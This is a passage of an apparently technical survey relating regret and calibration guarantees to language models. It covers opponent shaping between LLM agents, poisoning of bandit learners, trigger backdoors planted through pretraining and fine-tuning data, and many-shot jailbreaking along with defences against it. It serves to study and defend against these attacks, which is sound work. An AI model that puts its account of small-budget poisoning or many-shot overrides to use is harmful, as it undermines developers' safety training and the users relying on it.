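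Theory suggests that training can at least produce a low-regret algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, July 2026) analyses one layer of attention, the operation by which a Transformer combines information from different parts of its input. For one choice of the layer's weights, it adds up the past losses, multiplies the totals by $-k$ and converts the results into probabilities, which is the exponential weights algorithm with learning rate $k$. Park and Ozdaglar prove that for some $k$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, this choice is a stationary point of the regret loss, meaning that small changes to the layer's weights have no first-order effect on the loss.

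They also define a loss based on swap regret, the kind of regret that determines whether an opponent can manipulate a learner. For a model with several parallel attention units, this loss has a stationary point that implements Blum and Mansour's algorithm, with each unit acting as one copy of exponential weights. Training could stay at such a point once it got there, but the theorems do not show that it will get there, and they cover only a single simplified layer with random losses.

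### Exploiting a model that keeps learning

An opponent has more ways to influence a model whose weights change in response to the game. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a very small open model, to play against each other. The naive learner updates its weights after every 20-round game using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning rule that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The other copy, the "shaper", updates only after a series of five games, to maximise its total reward over the series. Its prompt also includes a count of how often each pair of actions has occurred. It can therefore learn how its play in one game changes the opponent's behaviour in the next, without knowing the opponent's update rule.

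The table gives average payoffs per round in 100 games played after training. The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, or ten for two naive learners playing Chicken. The last column gives the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn in the one-round game by committing to a fixed mix of actions.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | Stackelberg value |
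|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner ended up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper had cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The learner would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, whatever the shaper did, so its external regret was at least 0.9 per round. In matching pennies, the shaper played heads and tails about equally often, so any fixed choice would have roughly broken even. The learner lost nearly every round, so its regret was about 0.99 per round.

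The naive learner therefore failed even the weaker norm of low external regret, which would have been enough to prevent this loss because matching pennies is a zero-sum game. The experiment shows that an ordinary training rule can be very exploitable, but it doesn't test how a language model with a no-regret rule would do.

In Chicken, by contrast, the shaper's behavior does not count as manipulation under the definition of manipulability. Each player either swerves or goes straight, and if both go straight, both do very badly. The shaper learned to go straight and its opponent learned to swerve, which is the best response. The opponent had almost no regret, and the shaper earned only what it could have earned by committing to go straight from the start.

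Garcia Segura and colleagues found that giving an ordinary learner the shaper's extra information was not enough to produce these results. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that started out much more or much less cooperative. Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, where both players earn the most if they coordinate, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent each earned 3.96. All the games had two players who each chose between two actions with a single word or letter, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to agents that can negotiate.

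### How much money a bookie could make

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) treats a model's probabilities as prices in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule, and measures incoherence as the largest profit a trader can guarantee by changing those prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from $q$ to $p$ gains $\ln(p/q)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ if it does not.

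Suppose a model gives an event probability $q$ and its opposite probability $r$. The trader moves these to $p$ and $1-p$. Let $a = \sqrt{q(1-r)}$ and $b = \sqrt{(1-q)r}$. The trader's total gain is $2\ln(p/a)$ if the event happens and $2\ln\frac{1-p}{b}$ if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is highest when the two are equal, which happens at $p = a/(a+b)$, and it is then

$$-2\ln(a+b).$$

If the model's probabilities are 50% and 60%, the trader changes them to about 45% and 55% and makes 0.01 whichever outcome occurs. If the model's probabilities add up to 100%, the profit is zero. This score distinguishes slight noise from serious incoherence, which a test for whether a Dutch book exists does not.

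Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to eight models from 2024. The questions came from prediction sites and news articles, and the models answered each one separately. One check asks for the probability of $P$, the probability of $Q$ if $P$ happens, and the probability of both, which should be the product of the first two. The researchers counted a failure whenever someone betting against the model's probabilities could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01.

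On questions from prediction sites, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, 56% of those that asked the same question in different words, and 41% of those on conditional probabilities. Its average score on an event and its opposite was 0.07, which is what a model would get for assigning them probabilities of 50% and 75%.

Models that were more coherent also tended to forecast better. The correlation between the average incoherence score and the Brier score, where lower is better for both, was 0.62 on questions from prediction sites and 0.49 on questions from the news. Part of this is because stronger models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional-probability check had stronger correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, but the check on an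 event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and replacing its answers with the prices the trader would choose. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their coherence on other checks or their accuracy, as measured by Brier score. The accuracy result fits the theory, since a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

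These checks test for Dutch books whose bets are all placed at one time. Testing for Dutch strategies would mean asking the model how likely $Q$ is if $P$ happens, then telling it that $P$ has happened and asking again. If its answer predictably changed, a bookie could exploit the difference, as in the barometer example.

### Calibration when someone chooses the outcomes

The Brier scores Paleka and colleagues report do not show whether a model is calibrated, because they combine calibration with refinement. The models they tested also saw no outcomes between questions, so they could not correct their forecasts. To test the norm behind the Foster–Vohra theorem, an experimenter would have to reveal each outcome before asking for the next forecast, and choose some outcomes to make the model fail.

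Language models are commonly run with fixed weights and a setting that always selects the most probable next word. A model run this way is in effect a deterministic forecaster, so the Oakes–Dawid adversary can force a calibration error of at least $T/2$, however well calibrated the model is on ordinary questions.

Sampling the model's words at random doesn't necessarily help against an adversary. Suppose the model answers 70% half the time and 80% the other half. The adversary can choose the outcome 0 without knowing which answer is coming, since both forecasts will then miss by more than one half. A Foster–Vohra forecaster uses its past errors to set the probabilities of its random choices, which ordinary sampling of words doesn't do. A developer can add this dependence on past errors by passing the model's forecasts through the randomised version of Foster and Hart's corrector, whose output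 is calibrated whatever forecasts it receives.

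## What do the guarantees cover when training data are poisoned?

A regret bound compares a learner with the best fixed choice on the data it received. If someone has tampered with those data, the learner's owner may care more about the comparison on the untampered data. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) give the example of a website that learns from clicks which content to recommend. Malicious users supply some of the clicks, but the site's owner wants to serve everyone else well.

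Poisoning means altering or adding training data or feedback in order to steer what a learner learns. Let $\ell_t(a)$ be the true loss of action $a$ in round $t$, and $\tilde\ell_t(a)$ its loss after any tampering. The regret on the received data is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \tilde\ell_t(a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^T \tilde\ell_t(a),$$

and the clean regret is the same expression with the true losses. An ordinary no-regret guarantee limits only the regret on the received data.

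### Steering a no-regret learner

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) studies a learner that receives only the loss of the action it played. An attacker between the learner and its environment observes each action and its loss, and can replace the loss with any number between 0 and 1. The attacker aims to make the learner play a particular target action while keeping the total size of the changes small. It doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

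Suppose the target's true loss never exceeds $1-\rho$, for some $\rho > 0$. The attacker leaves the target's losses alone and reports a loss of 1 for every other action. From the learner's side this is just another environment, so its regret bound still holds there. But in this environment every round on another action adds at least $\rho$ to its regret. If its regret is at most $MT^\alpha$ for some constant $M$ and some $\alpha$ below 1, it can therefore spend at most $MT^\alpha/\rho$ rounds on other actions. The attacker pays only in those rounds, and at most 1 in each, so

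$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rounds on target}] \ge T - \frac{MT^\alpha}{\rho}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{attacker's cost}] \le \frac{MT^\alpha}{\rho}.$$

The learner plays the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the attacker's average cost per round also vanishes. A better regret rate lowers the cost of steering the learner. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, $T^\alpha$ is 10,000 for a learner with $\alpha = 2/3$ and 1,000 for one with $\alpha = 1/2$.

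In one experiment with EXP3, the attacker's target action always had a true loss of 0.5 and the only other action a true loss of 0. Over a million rounds, EXP3 played the target 1.5% of the time without interference and 98.5% of the time under attack, at an average cost to the attacker of about 0.01 per round.

| | Received data | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's loss | 507,000 | 493,000 |
| Best fixed action's loss | 500,000 | 0 |
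| Regret | 7,000 | 493,000 |

EXP3's regret was 0.007 per round on the data it received, but on the clean data it did almost as badly as a learner that always played the worse action.

Steering requires larger changes to the reported losses if the target's true loss is always 1, because the attacker must then also lower the target's reported loss slightly. EXP3 still played such a target in 92% of a million rounds, with the attacker changing the reported loss by an average of 0.11 per round. Ma and Zhou also attacked a version of EXP3 designed to withstand limited tampering. In the first experiment, even its most cautious setting played the target in 63% of rounds, though the average change rose to 0.37 per round.

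Low clean regret would not prevent all steering either. If two products are equally popular, a recommender that always shows the first has no regret, but the seller of the second loses all its business.

### Bounds that grow with the amount of tampering

Some guarantees do apply to the clean data, but they depend on the amount of tampering. Let $C$ be the largest change to any action's loss in each round, summed over all rounds. Replacing the received losses with the true ones changes the learner's total loss and any fixed action's total loss by at most $C$ each. Amir and colleagues use this to show that regret on the clean data exceeds regret on the received data by at most $2C$.

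This is consistent with Ma and Zhou's result because $C$ also counts changes to actions that the learner did not play. Their attack amounts to giving the better action a loss of 1 instead of 0 in each of the million rounds, so $C$ is a million. The attacker has to make only about 14,500 of those changes because the learner never sees the others.

Amir and colleagues get a stronger result when nature draws the true losses independently from one fixed distribution. The learner sees the losses of all $N$ actions after each round, and the best action beats every other by at least $\Delta$ on average. Let $R$ be the learner's expected clean regret against the best action. For exponential weights with learning rate $\eta$, a refined version of the usual bound on the received data contains the term $\eta$ times the expected number of rounds on other actions. Each of those rounds adds at least $\Delta$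 to $R$, so there are at most $R/\Delta$ of them. Including the $2C$ for tampering,

$$R \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + 2C + \frac{\eta}{\Delta}R.$$

Setting $\eta = \Delta/2$ and solving for $R$ gives

$$R \;\le\; \frac{4\ln N}{\Delta} + 4C.$$

With two actions, a gap of $\Delta = 0.1$ and $C = 100$, the bound is 428, however long the game lasts. A version with a decreasing learning rate has a bound of the same order and doesn't need $\Delta$ or $C$ as inputs.

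Some dependence on $C$ is unavoidable. Suppose one action always loses 0 and the other always loses 1, but the adversary reports 0 for both in the first $C$ rounds. The learner cannot tell the actions apart in those rounds and loses $C/2$ on average.

Bounds of this kind began with learners that see only the reward of the action they play. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) studied such learners in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. Standard algorithms for independent rewards try every action for a while and then permanently drop those that look worse. An adversary can therefore make them drop the best action by corrupting only on the order of $\log T$ early rounds.

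Lykouris and colleagues instead run several copies of such an algorithm at different speeds. In each round the learner picks a copy at random, choosing slower copies less often, so those copies encounter less corruption. When a slower copy drops an action, the faster ones must drop it too. The regret grows linearly with $C$, and they prove that no algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data can avoid this. They measure regret on the corrupted rewards, but switching to the clean ones adds at most $2C$. Their bound also divides $C$ by the gaps between actions, so it is weak when two actions are nearly tied. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) removes that division.

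In these models the adversary knows the learner's probabilities but must tamper before the learner draws its action. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study an attacker who moves afterwards, as Ma and Zhou's does. The learner's randomness then offers no protection, just as randomizing doesn't help a forecaster if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. From here on, $C$ counts only changes to the rewards the learner sees. If the learner knows a limit on $C$ in advance, it can widen its margins of error to allow for the tampering, and with $K$ actions its extra regret is of order $KC$. If it doesn't know a limit, the paper's algorithm has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ up to logarithmic factors, which is useless once $C$ reaches about $\sqrt T$.

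They also give a general form of the trade-off that Ma and Zhou found. If an algorithm has regret $R_T$ without an attack, some attack with a budget of order $R_T$ makes its clean regret grow in proportion to $T$. A logarithmic budget is therefore enough against algorithms with logarithmic regret. Jun, Ma and colleagues had already shown this for two popular algorithms in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), with an attacker who doesn't know the average rewards. Their attacker lowers the rewards of the other actions instead of raising the target's, because raising the target's would use up budget in nearly every round of a successful attack.

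### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

The bounds above assume limited tampering but let the adversary falsify feedback. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) instead considers an adversary that may inject any number of inputs, but every label the learner sees is correct. In each round the learner predicts a label of 0 or 1, or abstains. Mistakes count against it in every round, while abstentions count only if the input was clean, which the learner is never told.

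Suppose the clean inputs are numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the correct label is 1 exactly when the number is above an unknown cut-off. If the learner had to predict every time, an adversary could make every prediction wrong by repeatedly choosing inputs in the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie.

A learner that can abstain does much better. For an input inside that range, it predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the range. Each mistake therefore cuts the range at least in half, so after 20 mistakes the range is less than a millionth of its original length. From then on, the learner abstains on any input inside the range. Over a million rounds, it makes at most 20 mistakes and abstains on fewer than one clean input in expectation, however many inputs the adversary injects.

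For more complicated rules, the difficulty depends on the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. (It is 1 for cut-offs.) Goel and colleagues proved that total error of order $d^2\log T$ is possible if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, and conjectured that the number of mistakes could be of order $d\log T$. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved the conjecture in November 2026. They measure the remaining uncertainty by

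$$\Theta = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the probability that the remaining rules can label $k$ fresh clean inputs in every combination. The learner abstains if $\Theta$ would stay large whichever label was correct, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave it larger. Each mistake multiplies $\Theta$ by at most 3/4. Since $\Theta$ starts no higher than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, there are at most $d\ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes. The expected number of clean abstentions is at most $2T/\beta$. With $d = 10$, a million rounds and $\beta = T$, that allows 480 mistakes and two clean abstentions.

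The guarantee is much weaker if the learner doesn't know the clean distribution. If the adversary fixes the injections in advance, the learner can limit itself to about $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions on clean examples, for any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general. For $d = 1$ and a million rounds, setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives about 1,000 of each, ignoring constants. They have a similar result against adaptive injections for some classes of rules, including linear classifiers, but with large extra factors.

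All these results assume that one fixed rule from a known class determines every label. A poisoned document that pairs a phrase with the wrong response breaks that assumption.

### Why averages hide a rare trigger

An attacker may want a learner to behave normally except when a particular phrase or other feature, called a trigger, is present. Suppose there are two actions and 100 million rounds, and the trigger appears in 10,000 of them. One action is right in every round. The learner plays it except when the trigger appears, so its regret is 10,000. The standard form of the exponential weights bound that Amir and colleagues use is

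$$2\sqrt{T\ln 2} \approx 16{,}700,$$

so the learner can be wrong on every triggered round and still satisfy it. A sharper analysis lowers the bound to about 5,900, but the attacker could then use the trigger in 5,000 rounds instead.

Regret may not reflect the errors at all. If the second action is right on the few triggered rounds and the first is right on all others, a learner that always plays the first has zero regret, because regret compares it only with fixed actions, which don't respond to the trigger.

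Calibration has the same weakness. If harm occurs in the 10,000 triggered rounds and no others, a forecaster who gives it a 0.01% chance in every round is perfectly calibrated.

### Calibration on a list of subsets

Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration on each subset in a list $G$. For a subset $g$, let $g(x_t)$ be 1 if round $t$, with context $x_t$, belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The multicalibration error is

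$$\max_{g\in G}\;\sum_p \left|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p} g(x_t)\,(p_t-y_t)\right|.$$

If "rounds with the trigger" is on the list, the forecaster in the last example has an error of about 9,999 on that subset.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, the January 2026 paper that proved the $T^{2/3}$ rate for subsets defined partly by the forecasts, also covers subsets defined only by context. According to the paper, with only a few such subsets, the forecaster can run a separate calibrated algorithm for each combination of subsets a round might belong to. The error then grows no faster than for ordinary calibration. If the 10,000 triggered rounds have their own algorithm, Hart's bound limits their calibration error to about 464, or 0.05 per round.

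Running separate algorithms becomes impractical as the list grows, because $|G|$ subsets can overlap in $2^{|G|}$ ways. Other algorithms achieve an error of order $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log|G|}$, and the paper proves that the $T^{2/3}$ is unavoidable for some lists whose length grows only like $\log^3 T$. Both results omit further logarithmic factors.

The defender's main difficulty is that the attacker chooses the trigger and doesn't reveal it. The defender could list every possible trigger. There are $10^{40}$ strings of 20 characters from an alphabet of 100, but the bound depends on that number only through its logarithm, so it grows by a factor of only about 10. Over 100 million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is then about 2 million. That is a reasonable 2% of all rounds but 200 times the number of triggered rounds, so a bound stated only in terms of $T$ gives the triggered rounds no protection.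 A program that separately checked the rounds matching each string would also never finish. The list could also miss the trigger entirely if it were a topic or a writing style.

### Poisoned language models

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the collection grows. Attackers had been expected to need a certain share of the text, which would have made larger collections safer. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to give each a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger. The behaviour here was producing gibberish.

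About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

In fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model fine-tuned to use software tools. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive the usual later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoors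 can survive those stages and that tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal them.

The theoretical bounds also depend on the total amount of tampering rather than its share of the data, but they limit total loss. If a bound like $4C$ applied, 250 poisoned documents could add at most 1,000 to the total loss. The largest training set was as long as about 150 million such documents, so the average increase would be negligible, but a learner could satisfy the bound and still have a fully working backdoor.

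Measures of average quality also give no information about what a model does when a trigger appears. One such measure is how much a model's predictions of clean text worsen as the share of corrupted training text grows, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with that share, the damage generally grows with its square, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In their own training runs, the damage followed a power law with a different, non-integer exponent.

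Adding clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that all contained a trigger. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A model trained on the poisoned examples alone never answered in German. When the researchers added a large amount of similar clean data without the trigger, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect. In another experiment, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under one particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction hardly changed.

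Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with a certain kind of task, so either could predict the hidden behaviour, and the model mostly links the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule out that link, leaving the trigger as the predictor. This explanation fits their finding that unrelated clean data helped much less or not at all, but it does not account for the cases where enough poisoned examples created a backdoor without any clean data.

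These experiments used small language models, so the size of the effect in larger ones is unknown. But the results show that someone who tests a batch of data by training a model on that batch alone can wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

### Where batch training differs from the online game

An online learner can update after every round, but developers usually train a language model on a fixed dataset and release it with frozen weights. If the trigger appears only after release, a regret bound for the training run does not cover the inputs that contain it, and the model cannot learn from them. Good average performance in training would carry over if later inputs came from the same distribution, but an attacker can change that distribution by choosing how often to use the trigger.

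In training, the natural comparator also changes to the single setting of the weights that best predicts the whole collection. If the collection includes poisoned documents, that setting predicts them well too, so it has learned the backdoor. Reducing regret on the received data therefore pushes the model towards the backdoor, much as it pushes Ma and Zhou's learner towards the target action. Training a neural network also has no worst-case regret guarantee like the one for exponential weights, which chooses from a fixed list.

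Batch training does give the defender an advantage. A developer can examine all the data and the finished model before anyone uses it, whereas an online learner must act before it sees the rest of the data. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose the poisoned examples first, so the defender can adapt to them.

Developers using batch training can also seek a certified defence, which proves that an attacker would have to change at least a certain number of training examples to alter a given prediction. This guarantee concerns clean data and applies to individual outputs instead of averages. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends such proofs to generated text, and can also prove that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output. In one setting, it certified more than 90% of cases against a poisoning budget of nine.

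## What do the guarantees cover when a prompt contains hundreds of examples?

A user who cannot change a language model's training data can still supply data in the prompt. In many-shot prompting, the user puts tens to thousands of worked examples, such as questions paired with answers, in one prompt. One can treat the prompt as a data stream with one example per round, and the model's in-context learning as its update rule. The user writes the whole stream and can test it on the model beforehand.

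### A mixture that reads the prompt

A popular theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian updating over a mixture of patterns. Pretraining gives each pattern a prior weight, and the examples in a prompt shift weight towards the patterns that predict them best. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that this line of theory covers only patterns with a positive weight after pretraining. Researchers dispute the theory's accuracy, but it is a useful working assumption because it keeps the arithmetic short.

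Suppose the pattern is answering every question in rhyme, and its prior weight is one in a million. Each rhyming example is about 1.65 times as probable under this pattern as under the rest of the mixture. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, so each example favours the pattern by 0.5 nats, the unit of log loss. After $n$ examples, the logarithm of the odds on the pattern is

$$\ln\frac{10^{-6}}{1-10^{-6}} + 0.5\,n \;\approx\; -13.8 + 0.5\,n.$$

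| Examples | 0 | 10 | 20 | 28 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the pattern | 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 55% | 98.5% |

After about 28 examples, the pattern is as probable as the rest of the mixture combined. The model would show almost no effect after 20 examples, but would be nearly certain to rhyme after 36.

If the developer cuts the pattern's prior weight a thousandfold, the starting point falls by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, which the user can make up with about 14 more examples. To keep the pattern below even odds through 500 examples, the developer would have to set its prior weight below one in $10^{108}$. A weight of exactly zero would keep the pattern below even odds however many examples the user gave, but the model could then never learn the pattern from a user with a good reason to ask for it.

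### Why giving way satisfies the norm

The log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures guarantees that this model loses at most 13.8 nats more than the pattern over the whole prompt. A model that kept giving the pattern no weight would add 0.5 nats of regret with every example, reaching 250 nats after 500 examples. The model must therefore learn to predict according to the pattern to keep its regret low on the prompt.

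Moving towards the pattern doesn't violate the other norms either. The model does it by conditionalizing, so a bookie cannot make a Dutch book from the change. And a forecaster who still gave rhyme a 1% chance after 500 rhyming answers in a row would be badly calibrated.

The log loss used in these norms measures how well the model predicts the user's text. Whether the model should answer the next question the same way depends on a different loss, which measures the harm or benefit of the answer. The user wrote both the questions and the answers, and the prompt contains no feedback on how good those answers were. A regret bound for actions would need that feedback for each answer.

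The bound also doesn't cover the model's own reply, which comes after the last example. A model could therefore predict the user's examples perfectly and still answer in prose, as long as it can tell where the user's text ends and its own turn begins. Models don't reliably make this distinction, and many examples can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

### Fitting the mixture to real models

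Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the mixture theory into a formula and compared it with the behaviour of language models. Let task $m$ have prior weight $\rho_m$ and give each example probability $p_m$. If the examples are all alike, Bayes' theorem makes the weight of task $m$ after $n$ examples proportional to $\rho_m p_m^n$. The probability of the next example is then the weighted average

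$$\frac{\sum_m \rho_m\, p_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\, p_m^{\,n}}.$$

In practice they multiply $n$ by a fitted constant, because some kinds of example are more informative than others. In the rhyming case, suppose the pattern gives each example a probability of 0.90 and the rest of the mixture gives it 0.55. The formula then predicts a probability of 0.55 at the start, 0.74 after 28 examples and 0.90 after 40.

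Arora and colleagues first trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture and 1 to 16 layers on artificial text drawn equally often from five random processes. Models with at least three layers learned in context. The prior weights they recovered from the models' behaviour were roughly equal, matching the training data. They also fitted their law to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The table compares their law with three alternatives that have no Bayesian interpretation. Each figure is the typical error divided by the average value, so lower is better.

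| Law | Small models, all points | Small models, predicting from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The four laws were about equally good, except that the Bayesian law was clearly better at extrapolating from the first few examples. This is useful for a developer who has tested short prompts and worries about long ones. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

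The Bayesian law has the advantage that its terms are interpretable, so researchers can test which of them post-training changes. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on text from one of the five processes. A modest amount of training moved the prior weights sharply towards that process and left what the models had learned about the other four largely intact. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, changed more of what the models had learned, including about the favoured process, and all four laws then fitted less well.

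They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning had lowered the fitted prior weight of unsafe behaviours, but their weight still rose to its maximum as examples accumulated. Similarly, when the developer in the rhyming example cuts the prior a thousandfold, this delays the behaviour by 14 examples. However, the split between "prior" and "knowledge" comes from the Bayesian law itself, and the rival laws fit the same curves without it.

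### How far to trust the mixture

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the theory more directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial, and the order of the patients doesn't matter. A Bayesian who knows that order doesn't matter gives patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery. If the Bayesian first imagines results for the patients in between, the prediction for patient 100 should stay the same on average.

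Falck and colleagues had models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate such imagined data in simple artificial problems. The models' predictions held steady over short continuations but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This result counts against the analogous calculation, which gives every example equal weight wherever it appears. It does not expose the models to a Dutch book, because nearly all forecasters of the next outcome are coherent.

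Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order affects the models' predictions but ask how much this increases log loss. They showed the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 a sequence of 256 random binary outcomes and asked for the next. After they mixed its forecast with 1% uniform guessing, its average loss was 0.011 bits higher than that of the ideal Bayesian forecast. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.020 bits. The forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies.

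A model can therefore be nearly Bayesian by the measure that regret bounds use while breaking the symmetry that exact Bayesian updating requires. But Chlon and colleagues drew their sequences at random, so their result does not cover sequences that an adversary picks.

The rhyming calculation also assumes that the hundredth example counts as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that later examples add less. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a particular personality, and measured how readily it continued in that character. In their model, the log odds after $N$ examples are $b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $b$ is the log of the prior odds, so the personality takes over at

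$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The formula's predictions of this crossover had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. With $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to the simple sum. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and the first crossover still came at 28 examples, a thousandfold cut in the prior would move it to about 63, a delay of 35 examples instead of 14. That delay is still far short of hundreds of examples.

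Bigelow and colleagues also moved the crossover by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the log odds by a constant amount, as a change in the prior would.

### Making each example count for less

If post-training could reduce the evidence each example provides, and not just the prior, the user would need many more examples. At 0.05 nats per example, the rhyming pattern would need 276 examples to reach even odds. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) report in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning can do something like this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained a long run of bad answers followed by a good one, and others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles that the model had to learn from examples.

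Before fine-tuning, each added example made a bad answer more likely. Afterwards the effect was much weaker, and on some tests it disappeared. With 48 examples, nearly the most that would fit in its context, the fine-tuned model gave almost no bad answers. It still learned a harmless task from examples and refused fewer innocent requests than before. Removing the markers that show whose turn it is in a conversation helped further.

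This is good evidence that post-training can change more than the prior, at least in a small model and with dozens of examples. For one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the protection would end at around 256 examples, which would require a prompt about four times longer than the model could read.

The fine-tuned model is also worse at predicting the bad answers in such prompts. If it keeps giving them a low probability no matter how many it has seen, its log-loss regret on the prompt grows in proportion to the number of examples. The developer has deliberately given up the low-regret norm for this kind of text while keeping it for others.

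Another defence takes less compute because it doesn't change the model's weights. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) adds one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt, and reports that this substantially reduces the effect of the harmful examples in both open and commercial models. The simple mixture doesn't predict such a large effect. After 500 examples, the log odds in favour of the rhyming pattern are about 236. Even if the pattern gave a prose answer only one chance in 1,000, a single prose example would lower them by only 7. The paper instead attributes its results to a drift in the model's internal representations, which the last example partly reverses.

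### Training learners for hostile conditions

Other work from 2026 tries to build in-context learners that are robust from the start. The results differ in what the adversary can change.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a Transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. The model sees $N$ labelled examples of a new classification task, then labels one more input, which an adversary has shifted by a limited distance. The adversary cannot alter the examples. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on the worst such shifts across $T$ tasks.

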